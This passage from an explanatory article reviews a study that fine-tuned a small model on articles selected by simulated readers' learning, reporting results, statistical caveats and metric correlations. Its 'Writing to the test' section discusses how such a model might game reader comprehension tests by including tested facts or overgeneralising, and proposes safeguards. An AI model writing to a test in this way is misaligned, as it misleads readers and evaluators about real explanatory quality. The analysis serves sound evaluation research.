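The researchers next assembled 2,747 abstracts, each with several generated articles. They kept articles from which simulated readers had learned something and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on them. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples.) The baseline was the same small model without this training, which drafted an article and then revised it in the role of a magazine editor. People read articles from both on 20 topics, which gave 640 sets of answers:

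| Measure | Baseline | Fine-tuned model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | Not given |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | .032 |
| Gain | 44.6 points | 45.7 points | .695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | .048 |

Accuracy after reading was significantly higher with the fine-tuned model. But its readers started 1.4 points ahead and finished 2.6 points ahead, so about half of the lead was there before anyone read an article. The gain in accuracy from before to after reading did not differ significantly.

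The normalised gain just reached significance (p = .048), and a second analysis gave stronger evidence for it (p = .015). The measure is useful because readers who already know a lot have less room to improve. However, Soós and colleagues introduce it as a check on the ordinary gain and later treat it as their main result, which makes the p-value of .048 less convincing.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of articles by another model, which could have improved its writing even if the articles had not been selected for how much readers learned from them. To test whether selection helped, people would also have to read articles from a model trained on the unselected collection. The researchers made this comparison only with simulated readers, whose average gain was 16.8 points when the model was trained on selected articles and 14.9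 points when it was trained on unselected ones.

People who compared the articles side by side, with the abstract available, preferred the fine-tuned model's version 87% of the time. Readers also learned more from that version, but the difference was much smaller than someone who saw only the 87% would have expected.

The same test also compared automated metrics with normalised gain. Across the 40 articles, the correlations were 0.30 for the best version of ROUGE, 0.27 for BLEU, 0.23 for BERTScore and only 0.09 for an LLM's rating of the articles' clarity. All the intervals included zero, but 40 articles are too few to establish Soós and colleagues' conclusion that their measure captures something the others miss. The interval for ROUGE ran from −0.06 to 0.62, so the true correlation could be fairly strong.

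### Writing to the test

A model rewarded for readers' test scores may learn to supply answers instead of explanations. The risk is greatest when the model has access to the questions, as in Chan and colleagues' study of personalised summaries and in the first history experiment by Karell and colleagues. KnowledgeGain's model did not have the questions when it wrote the test articles, so it could not copy the answers into them.

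The fine-tuned model could still learn what kind of fact the questions tend to test, because it had trained on articles that did well on similar questions. One example in the paper shows how this might look. The fine-tuned model wrote that intermediate volcanic products were absent at Yellowstone, which was the point one question tested, while the baseline discussed the same rocks without saying so. That sentence may well help a reader, but the test can't show whether the article explained the geology better or just happened to include the tested point.

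The rules for writing the questions exclude details about how researchers did a study and require each question to read as a universal fact. A question about which chemical "has the strongest association" with a cancer would pass the check, but one about which chemical "showed the strongest reported association" would fail. An article that turned one study's result into a general truth would therefore lose no marks, although LLMs already tend to overgeneralise in this way.

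Soós and colleagues warn that optimising for knowledge gain could reward articles that make questions easy to answer at the expense of nuance and scientific caution. They also expect that training directly on the score, rather than using it to select articles, could produce larger gains but more overfitting to the questions. As a safeguard, they had people rate the articles' accuracy against the abstract, and the raters judged the fine-tuned model's articles more accurate than the baseline's.

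Google's researchers had a simpler protection because their loop never used comprehension questions. A developer who wants to train on reader learning could get similar protection by keeping the final test separate and having different people write its questions, guided by a list of what readers need to know. For the hay fever spray, that list would include who it doesn't help, so a model that learned to write to such a test would have to keep that qualification.
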